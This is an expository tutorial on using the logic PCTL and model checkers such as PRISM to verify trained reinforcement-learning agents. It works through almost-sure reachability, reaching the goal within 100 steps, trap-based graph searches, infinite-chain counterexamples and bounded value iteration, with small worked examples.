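# Two PCTL properties for checking learned agents: reaching the goal eventually with probability one, and reaching it within 100 steps

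## Agents as Markov chains, and the logic PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for stating how likely a random process is to behave in a given way, for example that a message arrives or that a component fails within an hour. Computer scientists devised it for systems that have to meet deadlines. Researchers now also apply it to reinforcement learning agents, programs that use rewards to learn which actions to take. They describe the agent and its surroundings in a mathematical model, write a requirement in PCTL, and run a model checker, a program that computes whether the model meets the requirement.

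The PCTL formula P≥1 [F goal] is true if the agent reaches the goal at some time with probability one. P=? [F≤100 goal] is the probability that the agent reaches it within 100 steps. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) checked a pair of this kind on an agent in a small grid world. They found that the first property was true and that the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps was 0.1. Both results can hold for the same agent because the first formula sets no limit on the number of steps.

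### The environment, the policy and the chain

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a set of actions. For each action available in a state, it gives the probability of every possible next state. A labelling attaches names such as "goal" or "collision" to the states where they apply. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) also defines the MDP with a reward function, which is needed for training but not for verification.

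The running example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, is an MDP that models a system trying to complete a task. We call its four states start, ready, done and failed.

| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | go | ready (1) |
| ready | safe | done (0.3), start (0.7) |
| ready | risk | done (0.5), failed (0.5) |
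| done | finish | done (1) |
| failed | stop | failed (1) |
| failed | reset | start (1) |

The most important choice is in the state *ready*. The safe procedure succeeds less often than the risky one, but when it does not succeed, the system starts again. The risky procedure succeeds half the time and otherwise fails outright, after which the system must either stop for good or reset.

The probabilities in such a table depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. In a grid world with a moving opponent, for example, the agent's own cell is usually not enough, because the chance of a collision on the next move depends on where the opponent is.

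A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. The simplest kind is memoryless and deterministic, a function π that assigns to each state s one available action π(s). Once a policy has made every choice, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities of the next state. This is the induced chain. If Tr(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then the induced chain moves from s to s′ with probability

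P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s))(s′).

The policy that always chooses safe gives a chain that goes from start to ready with probability 1, and from ready to done with probability 0.3 or back to start with probability 0.7. The chain never leaves the done state, which makes it an absorbing state, and never enters the failed state. A policy that chooses risk, and chooses stop after a failure, gives a different chain from the same MDP, with two absorbing states and an equal chance of ending in either.

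Policies can also choose at random or depend on the past. Forejt and colleagues give an example that does both. On its first visit to ready, the policy picks risk with probability 0.4 and safe with probability 0.6, and from then on it picks only safe. Each transition's probability is the probability of the action times the probability of its outcome, so the first visit leads to failure with probability 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 and back to the start with probability 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42. Because the next move depends on history, the states of the induced chain are whole histories. Under a memoryless policy, as in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), the chain keeps the states of the MDP, so a finite MDP gives a finite chain.

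Trained agents fit this scheme with small adjustments. A neural network that serves as a policy typically outputs one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. Gross uses the tool COOL-MC, which starts in the initial state, queries the network for its action in every state it can reach, and adds only the transitions that follow from those actions. Many agents see an observation O(s) instead of the full state s, so *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool of that name to policies for stocking blood platelets, replaces π(s) with π(O(s)). Nouwou Mindom and colleagues had no network to query. Their agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state, and they derived the chain's probabilities from those estimates after 2,000 training episodes.

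A probability computed on an induced chain depends on both the policy and the environment. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show this with Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. They compute the policy with the best chance of winning and build its chain, on which the probability of picking all the cherries is 0.773. A policy that aims for the cherries instead achieves 0.912 in the same game.

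### Paths and their probabilities

A path is an infinite sequence of states that the chain can produce. The probability of a prefix, which is a finite beginning of a path, is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Under the always-safe policy, the prefix (start, ready, start, ready, done) has probability 1 · 0.7 · 1 · 0.3 = 0.21. Forejt and colleagues give a similar example in which the chain returns from its success state to the start half of the time, and the prefix (start, ready, success, start) has probability 1 · 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15.

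This multiplication is not enough for infinite paths. The chain can produce the path on which the safe procedure never succeeds and the system restarts forever, yet the product 0.7 · 0.7 · 0.7 · … tends to zero. Probability theory therefore assigns probabilities to sets of paths. The set of all infinite paths that share a given prefix gets the probability of that prefix, and the probabilities of sets with no path in common add up. These rules determine a single probability measure on the chain's paths, and every event that PCTL can describe has a probability under it.

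The event that the always-safe system finishes its task is a union of such sets, one for each number of restarts before success. Its probability is

0.3 + 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.7² · 0.3 + … = 1.

The chain still contains the path that restarts forever, but that path has probability zero, so the probability of eventually reaching the goal is still one. If only the first four steps count, the sum has just two terms and equals 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51.

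### The grammar of PCTL

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a path. With Φ for state formulas and φ for path formulas, the grammar is:

```
Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P∼p [φ]
φ ::= X Φ | Φ U≤k Φ | Φ U Φ
```

The letter a stands for a label such as "goal", ∼ for one of the signs <, ≤, ≥ and >, p for a number from 0 to 1, and k for a whole number of steps. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". For a path s₀ s₁ s₂ … the path formulas have these meanings:

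- X Φ ("next") is true if Φ holds in s₁.
- Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ ("bounded until") is true if Φ₂ holds in some state sᵢ with i ≤ k, and Φ₁ holds in every state before sᵢ.
- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") is true if Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ is true for some k, however large.

The operator P turns a property of paths into a property of states. P∼p [φ] holds in a state s if the total probability of the paths from s that satisfy φ meets the bound ∼p. In Gross's example, P≥0.99 [¬collision U goal] requires that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way.

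The operator F ("eventually") is shorthand, with F goal meaning true U goal and F≤k goal meaning true U≤k goal. Since "true" holds in every state, these formulas place no condition on the states the agent passes through before it reaches the goal. Let the hitting time T be the number of steps until the chain first reaches the goal, with T infinite if it never does. Then F goal is the event that T is finite, and F≤100 goal is the event that T is at most 100. An agent that starts in the goal has T = 0.

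State formulas may occur inside path formulas, so requirements can be nested. Forejt and colleagues cite an example from a case study, in which a system that is out of operation must almost surely reach a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of running without interruption for the next 100 time units. "Almost surely" means "with probability one", so the property P≥1 [F goal] is called almost-sure reachability.

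### Assertions and queries

The model checker PRISM has a widely used notation for such formulas. In the style of PRISM's *Property Specification*, the two properties are

```
P>=1 [ F "goal" ]
P=? [ F<=100 "goal" ]
```

The line with `P>=1` is an assertion that, with probability one, the agent eventually reaches the goal. The checker returns yes or no. The line with `P=?` is a query for the probability that the agent reaches the goal within 100 steps, and the checker returns a number.

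Strictly speaking, the query lies outside PCTL, since the grammar requires a bound after every P. Forejt and colleagues describe it as a common extension that came from PRISM. It can appear only at the outermost level of a formula, because it returns a number and a nested formula must be true or false. Answering it takes little extra computation, since a checker generally has to compute the probability before comparing it with a threshold. The exception is a threshold of one, which on a finite chain can be checked by looking only at which transitions are possible. The number is more informative than a verdict. In Gross's illustration, a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82 satisfies the assertion with threshold 0.8 and violates the one with threshold 0.9, and both verdicts follow from the 0.82.

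Both lines are written for a Markov chain. On an MDP, where the choices are still open, PRISM checks an assertion against every possible policy, and a query has to specify either the smallest probability (`Pmin=?`) or the largest (`Pmax=?`). In the four-state example, the smallest probability of ever reaching done is 0.5, from choosing risk and then stop, and the largest is 1. So P≥1 [F done] is false for the MDP but true for the chain induced by the always-safe policy. Checking a particular trained agent therefore requires the chain induced by that agent's policy.

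Nouwou Mindom and colleagues wrote their assertion slightly differently, as `P>=1 [G F (Agent = g)]`, where g is the goal's location. G means "always", so G F goal is true of a path that visits the goal infinitely often, a property called repeated reachability. An agent that reaches its goal once and then leaves for good satisfies F goal but violates G F goal. If the goal is absorbing, the two properties are equivalent, because a path that reaches the goal stays there. PCTL's grammar does not allow G F goal, because an F cannot follow a G without a P in between, but PRISM accepts it as part of a richer logic.

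### How long a step lasts

The 100 in F≤100 counts transitions of the model, and whoever builds the model decides how long a transition takes. Sutton and Barto point out in their chapter that time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time and can be successive stages of decision-making of any length. In their example of a robot that collects empty cans, one step may be a period of searching, a period of waiting, or a trip home to recharge. 100 steps take ten seconds for a controller that decides ten times a second, but more than three months for one that decides once a day.

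The same system can take a different number of steps depending on how it is modelled. Volk and colleagues split each round of Orchard into two transitions, the throw of the die and the move that follows, to keep chance and choice apart. A bound of 100 steps on their model is therefore a bound of 50 rounds. They count the throws and bound that count instead, which directly gives the probability of winning within a given number of rounds. Splitting rounds this way does not change whether P≥1 [F goal] holds, but it can greatly change the value of P=? [F≤100 goal].

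In the grid world used by Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, each step is a move to a neighbouring cell. The grid is six cells by six, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, so the shortest route takes ten steps. The 100-step bound is ten times that, and is also the limit at which they cut off a training episode.

### Soft deadlines

Hansson and Jonsson designed PCTL, which they published in 1994, with deadlines in mind. They added time and probability to computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke, Emerson and Sistla had designed for systems without probabilities. Earlier probabilistic logics could state only that something happens with probability one or with probability above zero, but engineers often need to specify a probability in between. A typical requirement is that service follows a request within two seconds in at least 98% of cases. Hansson and Jonsson called this kind of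 requirement a soft deadline, as opposed to a hard deadline, which allows no exceptions.

They arranged the possible properties in a table, with the bound on time along one side and the bound on probability along the other. Applied to an agent with a goal, that arrangement looks like this:

| | Probability above 0 | Probability at least p, for a p between 0 and 1 | Probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
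| **No time limit** | Some path reaches the goal | The agent reaches the goal at some time with probability p or more | Almost-sure reachability, P≥1 [F goal] |
| **Within k steps** | Some path reaches the goal in k steps or fewer | Soft deadline, P≥p [F≤k goal] | Hard deadline: every path reaches the goal in k steps or fewer |

Almost-sure reachability is in the top right corner, with the strictest probability requirement and no time limit. The query P=? [F≤100 goal] belongs to the row below. It has no threshold, but its value determines which soft deadlines at k = 100 the agent meets. A checker computes this value one step at a time. The grid-world agent's value is 0.1, so it meets only the deadlines that require a probability of 0.1 or less, and it falls far short of 98%.

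## Reaching the goal with probability one

P≥1 [F goal] is true in a state s if the hitting time T is finite with probability one:

Pr(T < ∞) = 1, for a chain that starts in s.

No probability exceeds one, so "at least one" and "equal to one" mean the same here, and many texts write P=1 instead of P≥1.

The probability that T is finite is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that T is at most k. For the always-safe policy in the four-state example, these probabilities approach one but never reach it, so a program that only computed them one after another could never confirm that the limit is exactly one. On a finite chain, a different method can check this without any arithmetic.

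### No trap within reach

A trap is a state from which no path leads to the goal. On a finite Markov chain, the traps settle whether the property holds:

If every goal state is absorbing, P≥1 [F goal] holds in the start state if and only if the chain cannot reach a trap from there.

Katoen (2018) presents this as the almost-sure reachability theorem in the RWTH Aachen University lecture course *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Making a goal state absorbing means replacing all its outgoing transitions with a single transition back to itself. This removes whatever the agent might do after reaching the goal, but it does not change the probability of reaching it, because F goal places no condition on what happens after the first visit.

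The proof has two halves. For the first, suppose that the chain can reach a trap. Then some finite sequence of transitions leads there, and the product q of their probabilities is positive. This route does not pass through the goal, because the chain never leaves the goal once it gets there. So with probability at least q the chain enters a trap without visiting the goal, and the probability of eventually reaching the goal is at most 1 − q.

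Now suppose the chain cannot reach a trap. Then every state it can reach has a route to the goal. If the chain has N states, the shortest such route takes at most N − 1 steps, because it visits no state twice. Pick one shortest route from each of these states, and let q be the probability of the least likely one. There are finitely many of these routes, so q is above zero. Wherever the chain is, it has a probability of at least q of reaching the goal within the next N − 1 steps. The probability that it misses the goal in m such periods in a row is at most (1 − q)^m, which tends to zero as m grows, so the chain reaches the goal with probability one.

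*Advanced model checking*, an earlier set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, lists a positive form of the condition beside the negative one. In this form, the goal must be reachable from every state that the chain can reach, so the agent always has some chance of reaching it.

Whether a state is a trap depends on both the policy and the environment. In the four-state example, if the policy chooses risk and then chooses stop after a failure, the failed state is a trap and the task succeeds with probability 0.5. If the policy instead chooses reset after a failure, the failed state leads back to the start, so there is no trap and the task succeeds with probability one.

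A policy can trap an agent even when every action works as intended. Suppose a deterministic policy moves right in one cell of a grid and left in the cell to its right, and moves never fail. An agent that enters either cell goes back and forth between them forever. Both cells are traps in the induced chain, although an agent following another policy could leave them.

### Two backward searches

The theorem leads directly to an algorithm. We can illustrate it with a delivery robot that has five states. The robot leaves its dock and enters a hall, where it finds the delivery point half the time and otherwise goes back to the dock. After a delivery it returns by a ramp, but one time in five it falls off into a pit.

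| State | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|
| dock | hall (1) |
| hall | goal (0.5), dock (0.5) |
| goal | ramp (1) |
| ramp | dock (0.8), pit (0.2) |
| pit | pit (1) |

The algorithm finds all the states in which P≥1 [F goal] holds:

1. Make the goal absorbing. The transition from goal to ramp disappears, and the goal now leads only to itself.
2. Search backwards from the goal. The hall leads to the goal, the dock leads to the hall, and the ramp leads to the dock, so all of these states can reach the goal. Only the pit is left over, which makes it the only trap.
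3. Search backwards from the trap. The ramp leads to the pit. No state leads to the ramp any more, so the search stops. The states that can reach a trap are the ramp and the pit.
4. Return the remaining states, which are the dock, the hall and the goal.

The robot starts at the dock, so the property is true. If S is the set of all states, G the set of goal states, and Pre\*(X) the set of states that can reach X (including X itself), then the result is the set that Katoen writes as

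S \ Pre\*(S \ Pre\*(G)),

where the backslash means "without". The inner Pre\* is the search from the goal and the outer one is the search from the traps.

Without step 1, the backward search from the pit would continue from the ramp to the goal, the hall and the dock, and the algorithm would reject every state. That answer would be wrong because the robot can fall off the ramp only after it has made a delivery, when F goal is already true.

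Each search needs to look at each state and transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the total number of states and transitions.

Suppose the robot can now fall from the hall into the pit with probability 0.000001, and the probability of going back to the dock drops to 0.499999. The search from the goal finds the same states as before, and the pit is still the only trap. But the search from the pit now finds the ramp and the hall, and then the dock, which leads to the hall. The goal is the only state this search doesn't find, so P≥1 [F goal] is false at the dock.

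The probability of reaching the goal has barely moved. The robot keeps returning to the hall until it leaves for the goal or for the pit, and it leaves for the goal with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.999998.

About two runs in a million fail. The assertion P≥0.9999 [F goal] would still be true, and the query P=? [F goal] would show how small the change is.

The example also shows why a checker should not test for probability one by computing a decimal number and comparing it with one. A common method approximates these probabilities from below in successive steps, and an intermediate result of 0.99999 could converge to exactly 1 or to 0.999998. The procedure that Katoen describes starts with the graph searches, which identify the states from which the probability is exactly zero or exactly one. Only the other states go into a system of linear equations. In the robot's original chain,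 the ramp is the only such state, and its probability is 0.8.

### Only the graph matters

The two searches check only whether each transition is possible. The robot in the original chain finds the delivery point on half its visits to the hall. If it found the delivery point on only one visit in a thousand, the searches would follow the same steps and the property would still be true. Whether P≥1 [F goal] holds in a finite chain depends only on the chain's graph, meaning its states and the transitions with nonzero probability.

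Katoen calls a property qualitative if it compares a probability with zero or one, and quantitative if it compares it with a number in between. On finite chains, the graph alone decides the qualitative properties, including those with a step bound. For example, the agent is certain to arrive within ten steps exactly when every route through the graph reaches the goal in ten steps or fewer. In Hansson and Jonsson's table, the graph is enough to check the properties in the "above 0" and "probability 1" columns, but checking the soft deadlines in the middle column also requires the transition probabilities.

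In *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, McIver and Morgan (2002) reason about probability-one properties without using exact probabilities. They use "abstract" probabilities, assuming only that these stay some fixed distance from zero and one. Their simplest example is a coin tossed repeatedly. Even if the coin is biased, it almost surely shows heads at some point and tails at some point, as long as each side can come up. McIver and Morgan credit the general result to Vardi, who proved in 1985 that probability-one properties in linear temporal logic, a logic for describing single paths, do not depend on exact probabilities.

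To check this property, the modeler has to decide whether each transition is possible at all, and the answer can depend on an event as rare as one in a million. The modeler doesn't have to measure how often the robot takes a wrong turn in the hall.

Random exploration has a similar effect. During training, many agents choose a random action with some small probability ε. The induced chain then contains every transition that any action allows, and its graph is the same for ε = 0.1 as for ε = 0.0001. Exploration can make the property true. In the four-state example, a policy that prefers risk and stop finishes the task with probability 0.5 when ε = 0. If it sometimes picks reset at random, it eventually leaves the failed state and finishes with probability one. Exploration can also make the property false, if a random action leads to a state from which no action leads back. A result for an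 agent that still explores may therefore not hold once its developers switch exploration off.

### Infinite chains

The proof that a chain without reachable traps reaches the goal almost surely used the chain's finiteness twice, to guarantee that there is a longest route to the goal and a least likely one. An infinite chain may have neither, and then the theorem can fail.

Infinite chains also arise in practice. A model that counts something without an upper limit, such as jobs waiting in a queue, has infinitely many states. A policy that depends on the past can also produce an infinite chain from a finite MDP.

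The standard counterexample is a random walk on the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with state 0 as the goal. From any other state, the walk moves up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the goal is reachable from every state, so there are no traps, but the probability of reaching it depends on p.

Let x be the probability that a walk that starts in state 1 ever reaches 0. The walk can step down immediately, with probability 1 − p. Or it can step up to 2, with probability p, and then it has to come down by one level twice. The walk behaves the same way at every height, so each of these descents has probability x. This gives

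x = (1 − p) + p·x².

The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = (1 − p)/p, and the probability is the smaller one. If p is at most 1/2, then (1 − p)/p is at least 1, so x = 1 and the walk reaches the goal with probability one. If p is above 1/2, the walk drifts upwards and x = (1 − p)/p, which is below one. The chains for p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 have the same graph, but the first reaches the goal with probability one, while the second reaches it with probability 1/3 from state 1 and 1/9 from state 2.

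In the random walk, single steps keep their probabilities, but the distance to the goal has no upper limit. McIver and Morgan give an example of the opposite kind, in which the goal is always one step away but that step keeps getting less likely. A system carries a counter n. At each step it stops with probability 1/n², and otherwise it adds one to n and goes on. The probability that it never stops is the product

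(1 − 1/n²) · (1 − 1/(n+1)²) · (1 − 1/(n+2)²) · …

Each factor 1 − 1/j² equals (j − 1)(j + 1)/j², so nearly everything in the product cancels, leaving (n − 1)/n. The system therefore eventually stops with probability 1/n. If it stopped with the same positive probability p at every step, however small, the probability of eventually stopping would be p + (1 − p)p + (1 − p)²p + … = 1.

An agent can behave like this even in an environment with only two states, inside and outside. Suppose it stands inside at an open door and, at its n-th decision, counting from n = 2, walks through with probability 1/n². It can leave at every decision, but in half of all runs it stays inside forever. This happens because the policy depends on how many decisions the agent has already made. Under a memoryless policy the chain would be finite, and any positive chance of leaving would make the agent leave with probability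 one.

### Certainty on every path

CTL, the logic that Hansson and Jonsson extended, uses the quantifiers "all paths" and "some path" instead of probabilities. Its formula AF goal is true in a state if every path from that state reaches the goal. This is stricter than P≥1 [F goal], which allows paths that never reach the goal as long as their total probability is zero.

Katoen uses a small chain to show that P≥1 [F goal] and AF goal differ. A state s returns to itself with probability 1/2 and moves to the goal with probability 1/2. The probability of still being in s after n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, so the chain reaches the goal almost surely and P≥1 [F goal] is true. AF goal is false because the path that stays in s forever never reaches the goal, even though that path has probability zero. The same is true of the delivery robot, because one of its paths goes back and forth between the dock and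 the hall forever. PRISM's property language covers both logics, so a user can check both properties on the same model and has to know which one is meant.

On a finite chain, AF goal amounts to a deadline. If the chain has N states and every path reaches the goal, then every path reaches it within N − 1 steps. A path that took longer would visit some state twice before the goal, and the chain could then repeat that loop forever and never reach the goal. P≥1 [F goal] allows such loops as long as each has an exit that can still lead to the goal, so it implies no deadline.

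The difference also affects what the two logics can express. Katoen uses the random walk to prove that no CTL formula is equivalent to P≥1 [F goal] on all chains. The truth of a CTL formula depends only on the graph, so it is the same for p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, but the walk reaches state 0 from state 1 with probability one only in the first case. Conversely, no PCTL formula that uses only unbounded path operators and the thresholds zero and one is equivalent to AF goal.

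For finite chains there is a way across. Katoen gives the CTL formula

A ((EF goal) W goal),

in which EF goal means that some path reaches the goal, and W ("weak until") means that the condition on the left holds until the one on the right does, or else forever. The whole formula is true if, on every path, the goal stays reachable for as long as the agent has not reached it. This is the condition that no trap is reachable, and a model checker that knows nothing of probability can test it.

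Another way is to keep AF goal but consider only fair paths. A path is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also takes each possible next step from that state infinitely often. The path that stays in s forever is unfair because it visits s infinitely often but never takes the step to the goal. On a finite chain, the unfair paths have total probability zero, and P≥1 [F goal] is true exactly when every fair path reaches the goal. The slides from RWTH Aachen describe PCTL with only the thresholds zero and one as a variant of CTL with a strong fairness condition.

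### Returning to the goal again and again

Repeated reachability, G F goal, is a stronger requirement than F goal whenever the agent can leave the goal for good. Testing for it requires knowing where the chain ends up in the long run, which depends on its bottom strongly connected components. A bottom strongly connected component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain cannot leave. In the robot's original chain, with the transition from goal to ramp back in place, the only such component is the pit. The dock, hall, goal and ramp can all reach one another, but they don't form a bottom component because the ramp also leads to the pit.

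A finite chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits all its states infinitely often, a result Katoen calls the long-run theorem. To see why, suppose that some route from a state t has probability p > 0. The probability that the chain visits t n times without ever taking that route is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. So if the chain visits t infinitely often, it almost surely also visits every state reachable from t infinitely often. This means that no route leads out of the set of states it visits infinitely often.

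Katoen applies the theorem to Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device choose its own network address. The device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends several queries to check whether another device is using it. If it gets a reply, it starts again. Because it can always still settle on an address, the state in which it picks an address is not in a bottom component, and the probability that it keeps picking forever is zero.

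Repeated reachability, P≥1 [G F goal], therefore holds if and only if every bottom component reachable from the start contains a goal state. The robot fails this test because it can fall into the pit, which contains no goal state. It almost surely makes its first delivery, and after each delivery it gets back to the dock with probability 0.8, so it makes five deliveries on average before it falls. The probability that it delivers infinitely often is zero. In general, the probability of visiting the goal infinitely often equals the probability of reaching a bottom component that contains a goal state.

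PCTL does not allow a G directly in front of an F, but Katoen shows that on a finite chain the nested formula

P≥1 [G P≥1 [F goal]]

is true exactly when the chain visits the goal infinitely often with probability one. The inner part, P≥1 [F goal], picks out the states from which the agent almost surely reaches the goal. The outer part requires that the agent almost surely never leaves those states. In the grammar given earlier, which has no G, the same requirement reads P≤0 [F ¬P≥1 [F goal]]. For the robot, the inner formula is true at the dock, in the hall and at the goal, and false on the ramp and in the pit. The robot reaches the ramp after its first delivery, so the nested formula is false at the dock.

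An agent that has to reach the goal and stay there needs a stronger property, F G goal, which means that from some moment on the agent is always in the goal. For this property to hold with probability one, every bottom component that the chain can reach must consist entirely of goal states. A robot that kept leaving the goal to make deliveries and then returning would not satisfy it, even though it would visit the goal infinitely often.

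### A positive probability

P>0 [F goal] is true if the agent has any chance of reaching the goal. It is equivalent to CTL's EF goal, even on infinite chains. If some path reaches the goal, it does so after finitely many steps, and all paths that begin with those steps reach the goal too. The total probability of these paths is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is above zero.

The backward search from the goal is enough to check this property, with no search from the traps. In the robot's chain it is true everywhere except in the pit. It would also be true at the dock if the robot reached the goal once in a million runs and fell into the pit in all the others. Small changes to the robot's chain separate all four properties, each evaluated at the dock:

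| Chain | AF goal | P≥1 [F goal] | P≥1 [G F goal] | P>0 [F goal] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | false | true | false | true |
| The ramp always leads back to the dock | false | true | true | true |
| The hall always leads to the goal | true | true | false | true |
| The hall leads to the pit with probability 0.000001 | false | false | false | true |

### What the property means for an agent

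If a checker finds P≥1 [F goal] true for an agent's finite induced chain, then the agent cannot enter a trap before it reaches the goal. If it could, it would do so with positive probability, and the property would be false. The only paths that miss the goal are those on which the goal stays reachable at every step but the agent never reaches it, and together these paths have probability zero.

The property does not limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal. The delivery robot satisfies it whether it reaches the goal on half its visits to the hall or on one in a billion.

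## The probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps

The query P=? [F≤100 goal] returns the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps, which differs greatly between those two robots. Each robot visits the hall at most 50 times in 100 steps. The robot that finds the delivery point on half its visits has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵ of missing it on all 50. The robot that finds it on one visit in a billion has a probability of about 0.00000005 of arriving within 100 steps.

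For any whole number k, the bounded reachability probability P=? [F≤k goal] is

Pr(T ≤ k),

the probability that the hitting time is at most k. Being in the goal at step k is a different event, for which PRISM has the separate notation F=k. The delivery robot is at the delivery point after two steps half the time, and one step later it is on the ramp. So P=? [F≤3 goal] is 0.5 at the dock, while P=? [F=3 goal] is 0.

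### Counting down the steps

Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the goal within k steps from state s. Parker (2011), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a lecture course at Oxford, gives a definition with three cases:

- xₖ(s) = 1 if s is a goal state.
- x₀(s) = 0 if s is not a goal state.
- xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′) if s is not a goal state and k is at least 1, where the sum runs over all states s′.

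The probability is 1 in the first case, because the agent is already in the goal, and 0 in the second, because it is outside the goal with no steps left. In the third case the agent takes one step, which leads to s′ with probability P(s, s′) and leaves k − 1 steps. A Markov chain's future depends only on its current state, so the probability of success from s′ is xₖ₋₁(s′). The value in s is therefore the average of its successors' values for k − 1 steps, weighted by the transition probabilities.

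A program starts with the values for k = 0, uses them to compute the values for k = 1, and continues until it reaches the k in the query.

### Ten successful moves

Suppose an agent has to make ten successful moves to reach its goal. Each attempt takes one step. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The chain has 11 states, one for each number of moves still to make. If m is that number, the recursion for m ≥ 1 is

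xₖ(m) = 0.8 · xₖ₋₁(m − 1) + 0.2 · xₖ₋₁(m).

These are the first few values for the states closest to the goal:

| Steps left | In the goal | 1 move away | 2 moves away | 3 moves away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.896 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9984 | 0.9728 | 0.8192 |

The 0.896 in the row for three steps, for instance, is 0.8 · 0.96 + 0.2 · 0.64, and both of the values in that sum come from the row above. Continuing the table to ten moves away gives the probabilities for the agent at its start:

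| Step limit k | Probability of arriving within k steps |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.107 |
| 11 | 0.322 |
| 12 | 0.558 |
| 13 | 0.747 |
| 14 | 0.870 |
| 15 | 0.939 |
| 16 | 0.973 |
| 20 | 0.999 |
| 100 | almost 1 |

This chain is simple enough to check by hand. The agent reaches the goal within 12 steps if at least 10 of its 12 attempts succeed. Exactly 10 succeed with probability 0.283, exactly 11 with probability 0.206 and all 12 with probability 0.069, so the probability of reaching the goal within 12 steps is 0.558. The probability of not reaching it within 100 steps is about 6 · 10⁻⁵³.

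### Passes and powers

Adding up the probabilities of separate paths would be impractical, because about 17 trillion different sequences of successes and failures bring the agent to its goal within 100 steps. The recursion merges all the sequences that lead to the same state with the same number of steps left. It needs two multiplications for each of the ten states outside the goal, repeated 100 times, or 2,000 in all.

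The recursion makes k passes over the chain's transitions, so its running time grows in proportion to k times the number of transitions. It stores only the latest values and the ones it is computing. Forejt and colleagues report that value iteration, which makes the same kind of pass over an MDP, took 3.5 seconds to make 118 passes over a model with about 1.46 million states on a 2.53 GHz computer. A limit of 100 steps therefore takes little computing time even for a chain with a million states, provided that each state has few successors.

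The recursion also has a compact matrix form. In the version that Katoen (2006), in *Qualitative Properties in Markov Chains*, gives for a more general property, the matrix A contains the transition probabilities between states outside the goal, and the vector b contains each state's probability of moving directly into the goal. If xₖ is the vector of values for the states outside the goal, then

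x₀ = 0 and xₖ = A·xₖ₋₁ + b.

Writing out the steps gives xₖ = b + Ab + A²b + … + Aᵏ⁻¹b. The terms are, in order, the probabilities of arriving on step 1, step 2, and so on up to step k.

Another method is to make the goal states absorbing and keep them in the matrix. Let Q be the transition matrix of the whole chain after this change, and let g be the vector with a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for every other state. Then Qᵏ·g gives each state's probability of reaching the goal within k steps. This form allows repeated squaring as a shortcut when k is large. Six squarings, starting from Q, give Q², Q⁴, Q⁸, Q¹⁶, Q³² and Q⁶⁴. Since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, multiplying g by Q⁴, Q³² and Q⁶⁴ in turn gives the probabilities for 100 steps.

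Whether repeated squaring saves work depends on the size of the chain and the length of the deadline. Squaring an 11-by-11 matrix in the ordinary way takes 1,331 multiplications, so for the ten-move agent and 100 steps, the six squarings take more multiplications than the simple passes. With a limit of a million steps, the passes would take 20 million multiplications and repeated squaring about 26,000. For a chain with a million states, squaring is usually impractical because the matrix has 10¹² entries and its powers tend to fill up with nonzero numbers.

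The same passes can approximate the probability of eventually reaching the goal, which is the limit of xₖ as k grows, but the program has to decide when to stop. Forejt and colleagues stop one such calculation when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a pass, and the result is still off by about 0.0015. A query with a step limit avoids this problem because the program stops after exactly k passes, so the only error in the calculation is rounding.

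The two calculations also differ in their starting values. For the unbounded probability, a program can start with the value 1 in every state from which the graph searches have shown that the agent almost surely reaches the goal. With a step limit, only the goal states may start at 1. The ten-move agent, for example, almost surely reaches its goal from every state, so a program that started all these states at 1 would return 1 even for a limit of zero steps. Traps can keep the value 0 throughout, because the agent cannot reach the goal from them in any number of steps.

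Programmers also have to count passes correctly. Parker's iteration for the unbounded probability starts with 0 everywhere, including the goal, and sets the goal's value to 1 in its first pass. It therefore needs k + 1 passes to compute the values for k steps. Stopping after ten passes would give the probability for nine steps, which for the ten-move agent is 0, instead of the ten-step probability of 0.107.

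### The curve over k

As the program works towards k = 100, it computes the value for every shorter limit on the way. Saving the start state's value after each pass gives the whole curve at almost no extra cost. In PRISM, a user can leave the limit open as a constant,

```
const int k;
P=? [ F<=k "goal" ]
```

and then run an experiment that evaluates the query for a range of values of k and plots the results.

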